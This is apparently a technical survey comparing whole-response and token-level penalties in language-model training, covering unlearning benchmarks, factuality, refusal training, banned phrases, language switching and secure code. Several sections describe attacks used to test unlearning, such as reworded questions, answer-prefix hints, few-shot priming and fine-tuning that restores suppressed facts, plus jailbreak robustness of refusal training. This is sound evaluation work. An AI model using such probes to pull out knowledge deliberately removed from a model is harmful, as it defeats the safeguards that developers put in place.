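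The coarse penalty may have an advantage for related facts. Penalising "Halvorsen" alone makes the model less likely to produce the name after reading about the clinic, but doesn't directly change what it produces after reading the name, so "What operation did Halvorsen have?" may still get "a transplant". Penalising the whole answer also makes "received the first transplant" less likely after "Halvorsen", which is part of the reversed relation. Neither penalty acts directly on the patient's occupation, because the answer doesn't mention it.

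### Thirteen methods on reworded questions

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, UGBench, for *Erasing Without Remembering*. It covers 13 methods and three data domains: TOFU, questions about the Harry Potter books, and ZsRE, a set of facts that researchers normally use to test model editing. They adjusted each method's learning rate so that all methods preserved similar amounts of other knowledge. The table gives the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer for Llama 2 7B, without retain-set training, with the baseline they call DPO listed as refusal training:

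| Test | Trained without the forget set | Gradient ascent | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5% split, original questions | 14.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| TOFU 5% split, reworded questions | 12.3% | 60.2% | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| Harry Potter, original questions | 19.4% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 76.7% |
| Harry Potter, reworded questions | 19.6% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 73.5% |
| ZsRE, reversed relation | 17.0% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 63.8% |
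| ZsRE, alias for the subject | 17.0% | 83.3% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| ZsRE, one-step inference | 19.1% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods erase only the exact wording. Their results don't support this well. After such weak training, the models had barely forgotten even the original wording, so the results can't show whether forgetting carries over to new phrasings. On TOFU, the correct answer was less probable after a reworded question than after the original.

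On reworded Harry Potter questions, the gap to the retrained model ranges from 43.48 percentage points for NPO to about 75 for a method that only adds an instruction to the prompt. The paper describes the gap as "up to" 43.48 points, although that is the smallest of the 13 gaps.

TOFU's 1% split is more informative because the penalties had a real effect there. On reworded questions, the correct answer had a probability of 29.1% after gradient ascent and 30.9% after NPO, compared with 15.5% for the retrained model. Refusal training left it at 60.5%, but this overstates how often a user would see the answer, because the length adjustment takes a geometric mean over the answer's tokens. If refusal training cut the first token of a 20-token answer to 1% and left the others certain, the adjusted probability would still be 79%, though the model would give that answer only once in a hundred attempts.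 The model's replies overlapped less with the correct answer after refusal training (ROUGE 27.5) than after gradient ascent (43.4) or NPO (44.1).

Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of a reworded answer on the 1% split. Refusal training had the highest values, at 17.48% after the original question and 17.91% after a reworded one. Gradient ascent gave 10.84% and NPO 11.98% after a reworded question. These probabilities may not reflect leaks. The retrained model gave the original answers a probability of 15.5% without having seen them, since much of a TOFU answer repeats the question or is easy to predict.

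On ZsRE, all three methods did worst on one-step inferences, as one would expect if a penalty only affects contexts that resemble the training text. The alias results are more surprising, because using a different name for the same person seems a smaller change than reversing the relation. Wang and colleagues report identical figures for the retrained model on the alias and reversed-relation tests, though the questions differ, so one of the rows may contain an error.

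The PerMU paper found two possible causes of poor generalisation. The model still favours reworded answers, and after gradient ascent, the correct answer's first token rises sharply in rank in the network's middle layers. To address this, PerMU adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, so the model can no longer tell whom the question is about. It subtracts a fraction of the normal predictions from the predictions made with the noise, then trains the model to match the result. On TOFU's 5% split, this lowered the probability of correct answers to reworded questions to 30.1%, about half the value for gradient ascent. The figure for one-step inferences stayed at 70.3%.

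None of the 13 methods penalises selected tokens, so UGBench doesn't compare the two granularities directly.

### Scoring the worst wording

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Three language models reword each question. The researchers then ask the model being tested every version, both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourage it to answer instead of refusing. The fact counts as forgotten only if a judge model finds it in none of the replies.

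The judge replaces ROUGE, which can score a wrong reply higher than a correct one. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", ROUGE recall is 0.5 for "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.83 for "The capital of France is Marseille". Six people checked the judge's verdicts on 360 replies and agreed closely with them.

Taking the worst of many replies raises the score of any model that occasionally gives a fact. If each of 15 wordings independently had a 5% chance of getting the fact, at least one would succeed 54% of the time. On Singh and colleagues' dataset, this stricter test raised the original model's score by 31 points and the scores of unlearned models by up to 43. On RWKU's questions, it raised the score for gradient ascent with retain-set training from 0% to 22.1% and the score for NPO from 24.4% to 50.4%. But no method moved more than one place from its ranking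 under ROUGE.

Their dataset, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), has 100 questions to forget about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on five rewordings of each question and tested it on others:

| Method | Facts recovered by at least one wording | Accuracy on related questions |
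|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60.1% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 2% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50.4% |
| DPO | 32% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary loss on a refusal | 1% | 51.3% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% |

Sequence-level penalties can evidently carry over to new questions. The short answers probably helped, because a penalty on a whole answer of two or three words applies almost entirely to the words that state the fact. With answers this short, a developer gets most of the benefit of token selection without having to do it.

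Rewordings in the training data mattered less than one might expect. When Singh and colleagues trained on only the original questions for six times as many passes, the share of facts recovered was 0% for gradient ascent with retain-set training, 3% for NPO, 29% for SimNPO and 0% for JensUn. But NPO's accuracy on related questions fell to 14.1%, so the extra passes did more damage to related knowledge with that method.

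### How JensUn works

For each question, Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, repeats "No idea" until the text is as long as the original, unwanted answer, then trains the model towards that text one token at a time. This is a form of refusal training that affects the unwanted answer indirectly, without penalising it.

It replaces the ordinary loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and can't exceed log 2. If q is the current probability of the refusal token, the upward push on that token's logit is

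½ q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

whereas the ordinary loss gives 1 − q. At q = 0.001, the two pushes are 0.003 and 0.999. Refusal tokens start out very improbable, so ordinary refusal training begins with a violent change and JensUn with a gentle one. On the retain set, JensUn uses the same divergence to hold the model's predictions close to the original ones.

A refusal that depends only on the first few words might fail when a user hints at the answer. Singh and colleagues added the beginning of the answer to the question, such as "Per" for the volcano Perboewatan, and the JensUn model still did not reveal it. They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated facts, which can bring hidden knowledge back. Recovery rose from 2% to 51% after gradient ascent with retain-set training and from 1% to 40% after ordinary refusal training, but only from 0% to 3% after JensUn. JensUn's refusals spread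 slightly to related questions that the model should still answer, where 4.2% of replies were refusals or fragments of one. The figure was 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

JensUn also did well on RWKU, lowering recovery from 78.6% to 6.1% on ordinary questions and from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank items. Another form of refusal training hardly worked, leaving recovery at 74.8% and 89.1%. Singh and colleagues kept that method's default learning rate instead of tuning it, so its failure is weak evidence about refusals in general. The 1% result on LPF shows that the ordinary loss can also produce refusals that carry over to unseen phrasings.

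### Facts in reverse

A later paper from the same group tested facts that follow from the removed ones. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote three kinds of question for each of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. For one fact, the direct question is how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and the reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The indirect question is how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model has to work out which disaster is meant.

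They trained models on a version of the earlier dataset, which has only direct questions, and then on a new dataset, SUITE, which adds reverse questions and a much wider retain set. Each fact is worth four percentage points:

| Method | Direct or indirect, old data | Direct or indirect, SUITE | Reverse, old data | Reverse, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
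| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 12% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 28% | 12% | 92% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| RMU | 80% | 68% | 100% | 96% |

With the old data, NPO left nearly all of the reversed facts intact, while gradient ascent with retain-set training removed nearly all of them. Both put the same coefficient on every token of an answer, so granularity can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that NPO's penalty fades once the trained answer is improbable, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability and changes more of the model. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 86% to 64%, compared with 85% after NPO. On unrelated questions with the same sentence structure, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, it reduced accuracy from 36% to 6%, compared with 26% after NPO.

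NPO's improvement from 92% to 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic. Their answers all name the same event, so training only has to suppress that name. The indirect questions are a better test because neither dataset contained any. NPO improved on those too, but by only a few facts.

Suppressing a name everywhere would go too far. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter repeats first in the word "Challenger", models trained on the old data gave wrong or garbled answers with every method except their new one, JensUn++. SUITE's retain set includes questions that use words from the forgotten topic in unrelated ways, to teach the model where forgetting should stop.

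### Token-level penalties under the same test

Yüce and colleagues used Singh and colleagues' protocol to compare penalties of both granularities. Their forget quality is the percentage fall in the worst-case score. They subtract the percentage fall in the score on retained facts to get a net score, with a minimum of zero. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU's 10% split and Phi-3 on ten people from RWKU:

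| Method | TOFU: forget quality | TOFU: net score | RWKU: forget quality | RWKU: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 39.7 | 22.4 | 81.9 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 48.0 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 58.7 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 49.3 |

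Penalties that vary by token (WGA, SatImp and ATWU) generally did better than those that give a whole answer one weight. ATWU, which learns its token scores from conflict with the retain set, had the best net score on both benchmarks. But JensUn had higher forget quality on both, so ATWU's better net score came from preserving more of the retained facts, not from suppressing the forgotten ones across more phrasings. JensUn's TOFU result should be treated with some caution because the model's general writing deteriorated badly in that run, which may by itself have kept the model from stating some facts.

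Gradient ascent with retain-set training forgot far more on RWKU than on TOFU, where ATWU was more than twice as effective. The training text may explain much of this difference. RWKU has many paragraphs about each person that repeat the same facts in different words. TOFU gives one full-sentence answer to each question, so a uniform penalty can reduce the training loss by suppressing that wording instead of the fact. LPF's short answers contain little besides the fact, and the same method worked well there. These results come from different models and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

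TOFU also has a weakness under worst-case scoring, because some of its questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the author Takashi Nakamura has received international recognition for his works. A model with no information about Nakamura that guessed independently for each of ten wordings would be right at least once 99.9% of the time. A very high forget quality may therefore require the model to give fewer correct answers than random guessing would.

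Adding ATWU's learned token weights to other losses compares granularity in a more controlled way. On RWKU, the weights raised the net score from 0 to 6.4 for DPO, from 8.5 to 18.9 for NPO and from 22.1 to 37.8 for SimNPO. But NPO with token weights scored far below WGA's 51.9, even though WGA uses no information about which tokens carry the fact. WGA's advantage probably comes from weakening the penalty separately for each token.

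### Correct labels and the shape of the loss

Yüce and colleagues then separated the choice of tokens from the shape of the loss. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on TOFU's 10% split, and took the labels that Zhou and colleagues had made as the correct ones. These are the net scores:

| Token scores | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss | Saturated loss with the score in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
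| None | – | 41.5 | – |
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 | 78.1 |

With correct labels and gradient ascent, the penalty fell on exactly the right words, but the model still forgot less than half of what it should have. Combining correct labels with a saturated loss more than doubled the score of either alone. If their benefits only added up, the combination could have scored at most 39.5 + 41.5 = 81, and only if gradient ascent without labels scored zero. Each therefore seems to make the other more useful, though these results come from single training runs.

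Yüce and colleagues say that saturation limits over-forgetting of structural tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct labels already exempt those tokens from the penalty. Gradient ascent with labels also didn't ruin the model, since performance on retained facts fell by only 7.9%.

The uneven updates of gradient ascent may explain more. If one forgotten name has fallen to a probability of 0.01 while another is still at 0.9, most of the update goes to the first, even though it is already unlikely. The saturated loss stops pushing down the first name and keeps lowering the probability of the second. This matters more under worst-case scoring, where a fact counts as remembered if even one wording survives.

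The choice of settings could also have affected the results. For TOFU, Yüce and colleagues tuned each method by its extraction strength, which depends on the original wording, so the settings they chose may not be the best ones for paraphrases.

For the learned scores, moving the score into the exponent added a net 19.6 points, with forget quality rising from 61.9 to 84.4 and damage to retained facts rising from 3.4 to 6.3. Some of the gain may come from the modified loss more deeply suppressing tokens the scorer was unsure about, and a lower β in the ordinary version might have achieved part of it.

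### A good score on the original wording

The same experiments show how badly a test on the original wording can mislead. FUNDIAL uses a grammar tool to find the nouns in each answer. It then trains the model to match its own predictions, but with the memorised noun made less likely. Yüce and colleagues compared it with other token-level methods by subtracting the extraction strength of forgotten answers from that of retained answers:

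| Method | Difference in extraction strength | Net score under paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| ETW | 0.572 | 39.4 |
| WGA | 0.696 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |

FUNDIAL nearly matched ATWU on the original wording but scored less than half as well under paraphrase. ETW scored much worse than FUNDIAL on the original wording but slightly better under paraphrase.

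Extraction strength counts only exact continuations. If a model that once generated "Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired" now generates "Her books are mostly Love Inspired romances", the score can fall to zero even though the output still conveys the fact. FUNDIAL's training target may encourage this because it lowers the memorised noun's probability and leaves the odds between the other tokens unchanged. The next most likely token, which may well be a synonym or the start of another phrasing, then becomes the most likely, so a penalty limited to the right kind of word can still remove only one phrasing of the fact.

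### Factual errors and refusals

A signal of intermediate granularity also carried over better than a whole-response one in training against factual errors. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write several answers to each question and used a second model to mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected response. Standard DPO would reward incorrect sentences in the preferred response and penalise correct ones in the rejected response, so Mask-DPO gives both kinds of sentence a coefficient of zero.

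The Mask-DPO paper trained a model on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics. The share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The model that labeled the training data also graded these answers, which may inflate the scores for both methods. On FactScore, an independent measure that checks individual facts, the gain from masking was smaller, from 23.4% to 25.6%.

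On biographies, a kind of text absent from training, Mask-DPO raised FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. Much of this gain came from shorter answers. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, a related method that labels whole responses, reached 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct facts. The evidence for finer labels is therefore stronger for new topics in a familiar kind of text than for a new kind of text.

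The source of the training text had a larger effect than the mask. When another model wrote the answers, Mask-DPO scored 59.4% on the original test instead of 77.5%. Gu and colleagues also found that adding new topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. Unlearning targets one fact, whereas Mask-DPO has to reduce a general tendency to make errors, so for unlearning the useful variety is probably in the ways of asking about that fact.

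Zhao and colleagues tested token weights on refusals by adding them to DOOR, their combination of refusal training and NPO. The weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to refusal tokens that are much more probable under a safety-trained model than under the reference model. Each token's weight is the ratio of these two probabilities, raised to the power 1/τ. Their experiments used τ = 5, so a token ten times as probable under the safety-trained model gets a weight of about 1.6. Words such as "cannot" after a harmful opening tend to get the largest weights.

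W-DOOR was generally somewhat harder to jailbreak than DOOR, including on prompts from another dataset and with attacks that neither had been trained against. It also refused harmless requests a little more often. This evidence mainly concerns refusal training, because W-DOOR applies its learned token weights to the acceptable text and still penalizes each harmful answer as a whole. Zhao and colleagues suggest that giving less weight to unimportant words in the refusal also keeps refusal training from interfering with the penalty, because harmful answers contain many of the same words.

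### Banned words in other forms

Even a correct label on a word may not cover its close variants. In the one-token DPO experiments by Razin and colleagues, probability moved from "Yes" to "yes". *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem on a larger scale in translation from English to Czech, where most words have many forms.

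One experiment trained a model to translate English sentences without using the banned words listed after each one. On a standard test set, only 9% of the banned words reappeared unchanged, but the figure was 34% when words were compared by their dictionary forms. So for every banned word that reappeared unchanged, almost three reappeared with a different ending or another small change. In one sentence, the model avoided "diskusi", a form of the Czech word for discussion, by spelling it "diskuzi".

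Jon and colleagues then trained a model with stems in the list, hoping it would learn to avoid all forms of a word. Exact repeats of banned words rose to 22% and repeats in any form to 39%, and the translations got worse. The gap between the two rates narrowed from 25 points to 17, but only because the model repeated more of the banned words unchanged.

These bans were instructions in the input, so the experiment is indirect evidence about penalties that change a model permanently. A penalty might spread to related forms through shared parameters, as it does to related contexts. But it acts on tokens, and the same word can be split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. One of Jon and colleagues' banned words reappeared, spelled the same, because the model put a quotation mark in front of it, which changed its tokens. A developer who penalises "Halvorsen" would need training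 text that also contains the name in quotation marks, in capitals and in the possessive.

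## Which granularity damages fluency

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline they called unlikelihood. They kept it in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, but left it out of their tests on summaries and dialogue because it produced "generally meaningless responses". They printed two of its summaries of Reddit posts, both of which start with a few relevant words and then repeat "when" dozens of times.

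The paper cites Welleck and colleagues for this baseline, but the formula is different. The baseline maximises

log p(y_w | x) − α log p(y_l | x)

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and α is between 0 and 1. The second term is gradient ascent on the whole rejected response, not Welleck and colleagues' token-level loss, which can't fall below zero. Rafailov and colleagues blame the meaningless text on this unconstrained minimisation.

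The bounded loss, −log(1 − p), is only useful when it applies to each token separately, not when p is the probability of a whole response. If each token of a 30-token summary has a probability of 0.5, the summary's probability is about 10⁻⁹. The coefficient on every token is then also about 10⁻⁹ in size, so the loss has almost no effect.

With α = 1, the baseline has the same gradient as DPO without its shrinking weight. Both methods use the same pairs and granularity, so the baseline's repeated "when" is evidence that a penalty on whole responses needs to be limited. It doesn't show that such penalties always damage fluency.

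### Removing a model's favourite phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from overusing stock phrases in fiction. Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The researchers compared 2,000 generated stories with human text to find such patterns, and put the most overused ones on a list of banned phrases.

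The training data comes from running the model while a program checks its output for banned phrases. When one appears, the program returns to the token that began it, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Each correction produces one training example, made up of the text before the rejected token, the token itself and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

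This sampler removed every banned phrase without lowering quality, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. Banning the first token of each phrase outright was much worse for writing quality, which fell to 28 out of 100 with 8,000 phrases on the list. A ban on single tokens can still be crude because it applies in every context. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, banning the first token also removes every other word that starts with "cat".

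To build the change into the model, Paech and colleagues trained it with final token preference optimization (FTPO). Its loss is a weighted sum of three parts, all computed from the logits at the one position where the banned phrase would begin. If z is a token's current logit, z_ref is its original logit and Δ is the lead of an alternative over the rejected token, the parts are:

- **Preference:** a weighted average of log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) over the alternatives. The weight is (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1, so an alternative stops contributing once its lead reaches the margin m.
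- **Tether on the rejected token and the alternatives:** the average of max(|z − z_ref| − τ, 0)², which lets these logits move by up to τ at no cost.
- **Tether on all other tokens:** the average of (z − z_ref)², which penalises any movement.

The default margin is 2. If a single alternative leads the rejected token by 2, the rejected token still has 12% of their combined probability. If four alternatives each lead by 2, it has only 3% of the combined probability of all five. The number of alternatives affects how rare the phrase is when training stops pushing it down.

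These are the results for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 scored the writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens:

| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
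| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

FTPO removed 89% of 1,000 banned phrases from Mistral Small's output without lowering quality. Llama 3.3 70B was more prone to repetition, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer and removed 66% of the phrases.

### Restraint at a single token

DPO was trained on the same single-token examples as FTPO, so the table does not show that token-level training is better. On these examples, DPO's loss depends only on how far the gap between two logits has moved from its original value. FTPO's preference loss also uses gaps between logits, but FTPO compares several alternatives, tethers the logits, and stops pushing much earlier. It stops pushing an alternative once that token's logit leads the rejected token's by 2. With the setting that Paech and colleagues used for DPO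 (β = 0.1), DPO's push still has 54% of its initial strength after the gap has grown by 10.

They also trained versions of FTPO with weaker and stronger restraints on a smaller set of examples:

| Version of FTPO | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Average change in the rejected token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin cut-off effectively disabled | 98% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
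| No tether on the rejected token and alternatives | 95% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Stronger tether on these tokens | 56% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

Without the cut-off, the model's writing degenerated into repeating single words, even though each example still penalised only one token. Relative to tokens outside the comparison, the rejected token's odds fell about 40-fold with the default cut-off and about 800-fold without it. The extra suppression removed another 14% of the banned phrases, but the model lost most of its writing quality. Both tethers were still in place, but they only constrain the logits at the trained positions, so the damage probably spread to other contexts through shared parameters.

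DPO also did little harm when Paech and colleagues constrained it more strongly, with β = 1. With 1,000 banned phrases, it lost less than 1% in quality and removed 75% of the phrases. FTPO still did better, removing 94% with a similar loss in quality, but most of DPO's damage in the main comparison seems to come from the choice of β. To test granularity, they would also have needed to train DPO on whole stories, some containing the banned phrases and some not.

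### Answers in the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes switch to the wrong language, as when Llama 3.1 8B put Ukrainian words into a Korean answer. Software can find the first wrong token by its script, so this fault is well suited to comparing granularities. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

Token-level policy optimization (TLPO) has the model answer a prompt and finds the first token in the wrong language. It then takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position and checks whether each would lead to a wrong-language character. Training pushes the acceptable tokens up and the rest of the 16 down, with weights proportional to their current probabilities. The positive weights add up to ½ and the negative ones to −½. Because the total is zero, training doesn't directly push tokens outside the 16 up or down.

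Choo and colleagues intended these weights to preserve the odds between acceptable tokens, but the weights don't quite do so when they act directly on the logits. If two acceptable tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and the wrong one has 0.4, a step of size 1 changes these to 0.68, 0.10 and 0.22. The more likely acceptable token gains all the probability that the wrong one loses.

The table gives results under two rules because English words are often legitimate in other languages. ORPO is a preference method that trains on the preferred response in the ordinary way and adds a penalty on the rejected one. Accuracy is the average over ten general tests.

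| Training | Clean answers, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean answers, English forbidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO had the best combination under both rules. Ordinary fine-tuning, which penalises nothing, did the most damage, lowering the score on English maths problems from 78.5% to 59.4%. One likely reason is that it trained the models to imitate answers from a dataset, whereas TLPO changes single choices within answers that the model wrote itself. The source of the text may therefore also explain part of TLPO's advantage over the other methods.

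A whole-response method trained on the model's own answers would separate the two explanations. Choo and colleagues tried one, GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for any other, but left out the results because the answers kept getting shorter during training. A short answer has fewer places for a wrong word, so a single reward for the whole response encourages short answers.

DPO also changed the kind of mistake the models made. When English was forbidden and prompts were written in the language of the answer, DPO raised the share of clean answers from 83.5% to 87.9% but lowered the share of clean words from 99.7% to 95.9%. If clean and faulty answers are about equally long, wrong words made up roughly 2% of a faulty answer before training and a third afterwards. Some answers may have switched entirely to another language. With TLPO, 96.4% of answers and 99.9% of words were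 clean.

Choo and colleagues then kept the penalty at the same position and changed only how they chose and weighted the candidate tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, every version produced over 99% clean answers, but general accuracy varied considerably between versions, so applying a penalty in the right place isn't enough to preserve a model's abilities. The approach also needs a clear place to apply the penalty, and they expect it to be hard to extend to faults such as unhelpfulness.

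### Insecure code

A secure program may differ from an insecure one in a single number, such as an encryption key of 2,048 bits instead of 1,024. SafeCoder, the method in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), therefore compares the two versions of a program and applies the ordinary loss to the differing tokens in the secure version and the unlikelihood loss to those in the insecure one. On average, about 9% of the tokens differ. The training also includes 5 or 12 times as much general instruction data.

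He and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of granularity by removing the masks, so that both losses covered whole programs. HumanEval measures how many programming problems a model solves:

| Version | StarCoder 1B: secure code | StarCoder 1B: HumanEval | Phi-2: secure code | Phi-2: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Without masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
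| Without the penalty | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |

Training on whole programs was less effective, but it did no more damage. This is somewhat surprising because, up to the first difference between the two programs, the ordinary loss and the unlikelihood loss act on the same tokens in the same contexts, and they balance at a probability of 0.5, far too low for routine code. The general instruction data probably kept those probabilities up. He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with SVEN, an earlier method that targets the same kind of token but restrains training with a KL penalty. With the same security data, SVEN improved security only by producing working code less often.

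*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* applies a preference loss to the differing tokens. The method in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) is called localized preference optimization (LPO), and it adds the ordinary loss on the rest of the secure program. These are the results for StarCoder2 7B:

| Training | Programs with a security fault | Problems solved (HumanEval-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
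| Then a preference loss on whole programs | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Then a preference loss on differing tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

The sequence-level loss changed almost nothing, but the token-level loss seriously damaged fluency unless it was combined with the ordinary loss. In the paper, models trained with the token-level loss alone tended to write incoherent code that didn't parse.

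The settings help explain why the fine loss pushes so hard. It divides by the length of the whole program, and it falls to half strength only when the log-probability gap between the secure and insecure versions averages 0.54 per token. If 9% of the tokens differ, as in SafeCoder's data, the gap at those tokens has to average about 6, which makes each secure token about 400 times as probable as its insecure counterpart.

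The restraint did not always work either. On Mistral 7B, LPO lowered the share of problems solved from 37.1% to 28.7%, while DPO on whole programs lowered it only to 36.7%. On a second coding benchmark, all four models scored lower after LPO than after supervised training alone.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning. A teacher model marks the tokens that make a program secure, and each marked token earns a reward. The penalty for a vulnerability is spread evenly over the whole program, so only the reward is token-level. With the token rewards, 38.5% of C and C++ programs were both correct and secure, compared with 30.8% without them. Both figures are multiples of 1/52, so the difference may be only four tasks. General coding ability didn't fall.

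Scores for security alone can hide a loss of fluency, because a program that does nothing useful may contain no vulnerabilities. He and colleagues excluded programs that didn't compile but kept those that compiled and gave the wrong result. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that a security scanner passed 54.6% of SafeCoder's programs, while only 10.2% were both secure and functional. That figure doesn't show how much the training broke. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) looked at tasks the original models had solved, and found that SafeCoder and similar methods broke some of the working code. They often removed the risky part of a program or produced "irrelevant or garbage output".

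Quan and colleagues found the same pattern on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. SafeCoder raised one score that measures only security from 75.9% to 87.2%, but the share of C and C++ programs that were both correct and secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2%. Token masks evidently don't guarantee that a model will still write working code.

A developer might also omit the penalty. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) trained models only on secure programs, and these models wrote secure code more often than models trained with SafeCoder. However, the two methods used different data. The penalty also improved security by 5 to 12 points in He and colleagues' own tests, with almost no change in HumanEval scores.

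### What whole-response preference training costs

The harm DPO does to performance varies widely between tasks. On secure code, it changed the share of problems solved by no more than a point for all four models, though it also did little to improve security. In Choo and colleagues' experiments, it lowered general accuracy by 2.4 points with English allowed and 3.6 with English forbidden. Yuan measured the largest loss, a 30-point fall when a model trained on financial preferences had to choose one of five labels.

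Accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 training steps, almost entirely because the model chose valid but incorrect labels. Yuan started training at the full learning rate, which may have caused some of this early drop. Final accuracy across the eight runs ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%.

Accuracy understates how much the model changed. On the tool-call task, tokens of the correct answer became about a third as likely on average, but accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. The model always chose the most likely token, so a correct token could become much less likely and still be chosen. A user who samples from the model instead might see more errors.

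Strict scoring can overstate a loss of accuracy. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to have fallen to 61.6% because the model had changed how it wrote section names, such as "1" for "Item 1". When Yuan accepted either form, accuracy was 98.8%.

Yuan also cites Pollanen (2026), who varied β in Llama models and found a correlation of −0.91 between the size of the preference gap and accuracy on logic tasks. This fits the Antislop results, where DPO did more damage at low β. Neither study compares DPO with a token-level penalty, so the losses can't be attributed to granularity.

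### Repetition, diversity, grammar and refusals

Repetition is the clearest sign of a penalty that doesn't stop. It appeared in the "when" summaries after gradient ascent on whole responses. It also appeared when FTPO, which penalised one token per example, ran with its cut-off disabled. The squeezing effect would explain both cases.

Lexical diversity can fall well before text becomes repetitive. In Paech and colleagues' experiments, it fell much further with DPO than with FTPO. Each DPO example promotes a single replacement, while FTPO promotes several, so the number of alternatives may matter as much as the restraint.

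Both coarse and token-level penalties can damage fluency. Broken grammar is the symptom one would most expect from a coarse penalty, because most of the words it penalises are ordinary. SLUNG's penalty on toxic sentences left the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than masking did. But Paech and colleagues also saw spelling and grammar errors after DPO on single tokens, and the code that didn't parse came from a loss on differing tokens only. Penalising a few tokens can evidently cause errors like these in the rest of the text.

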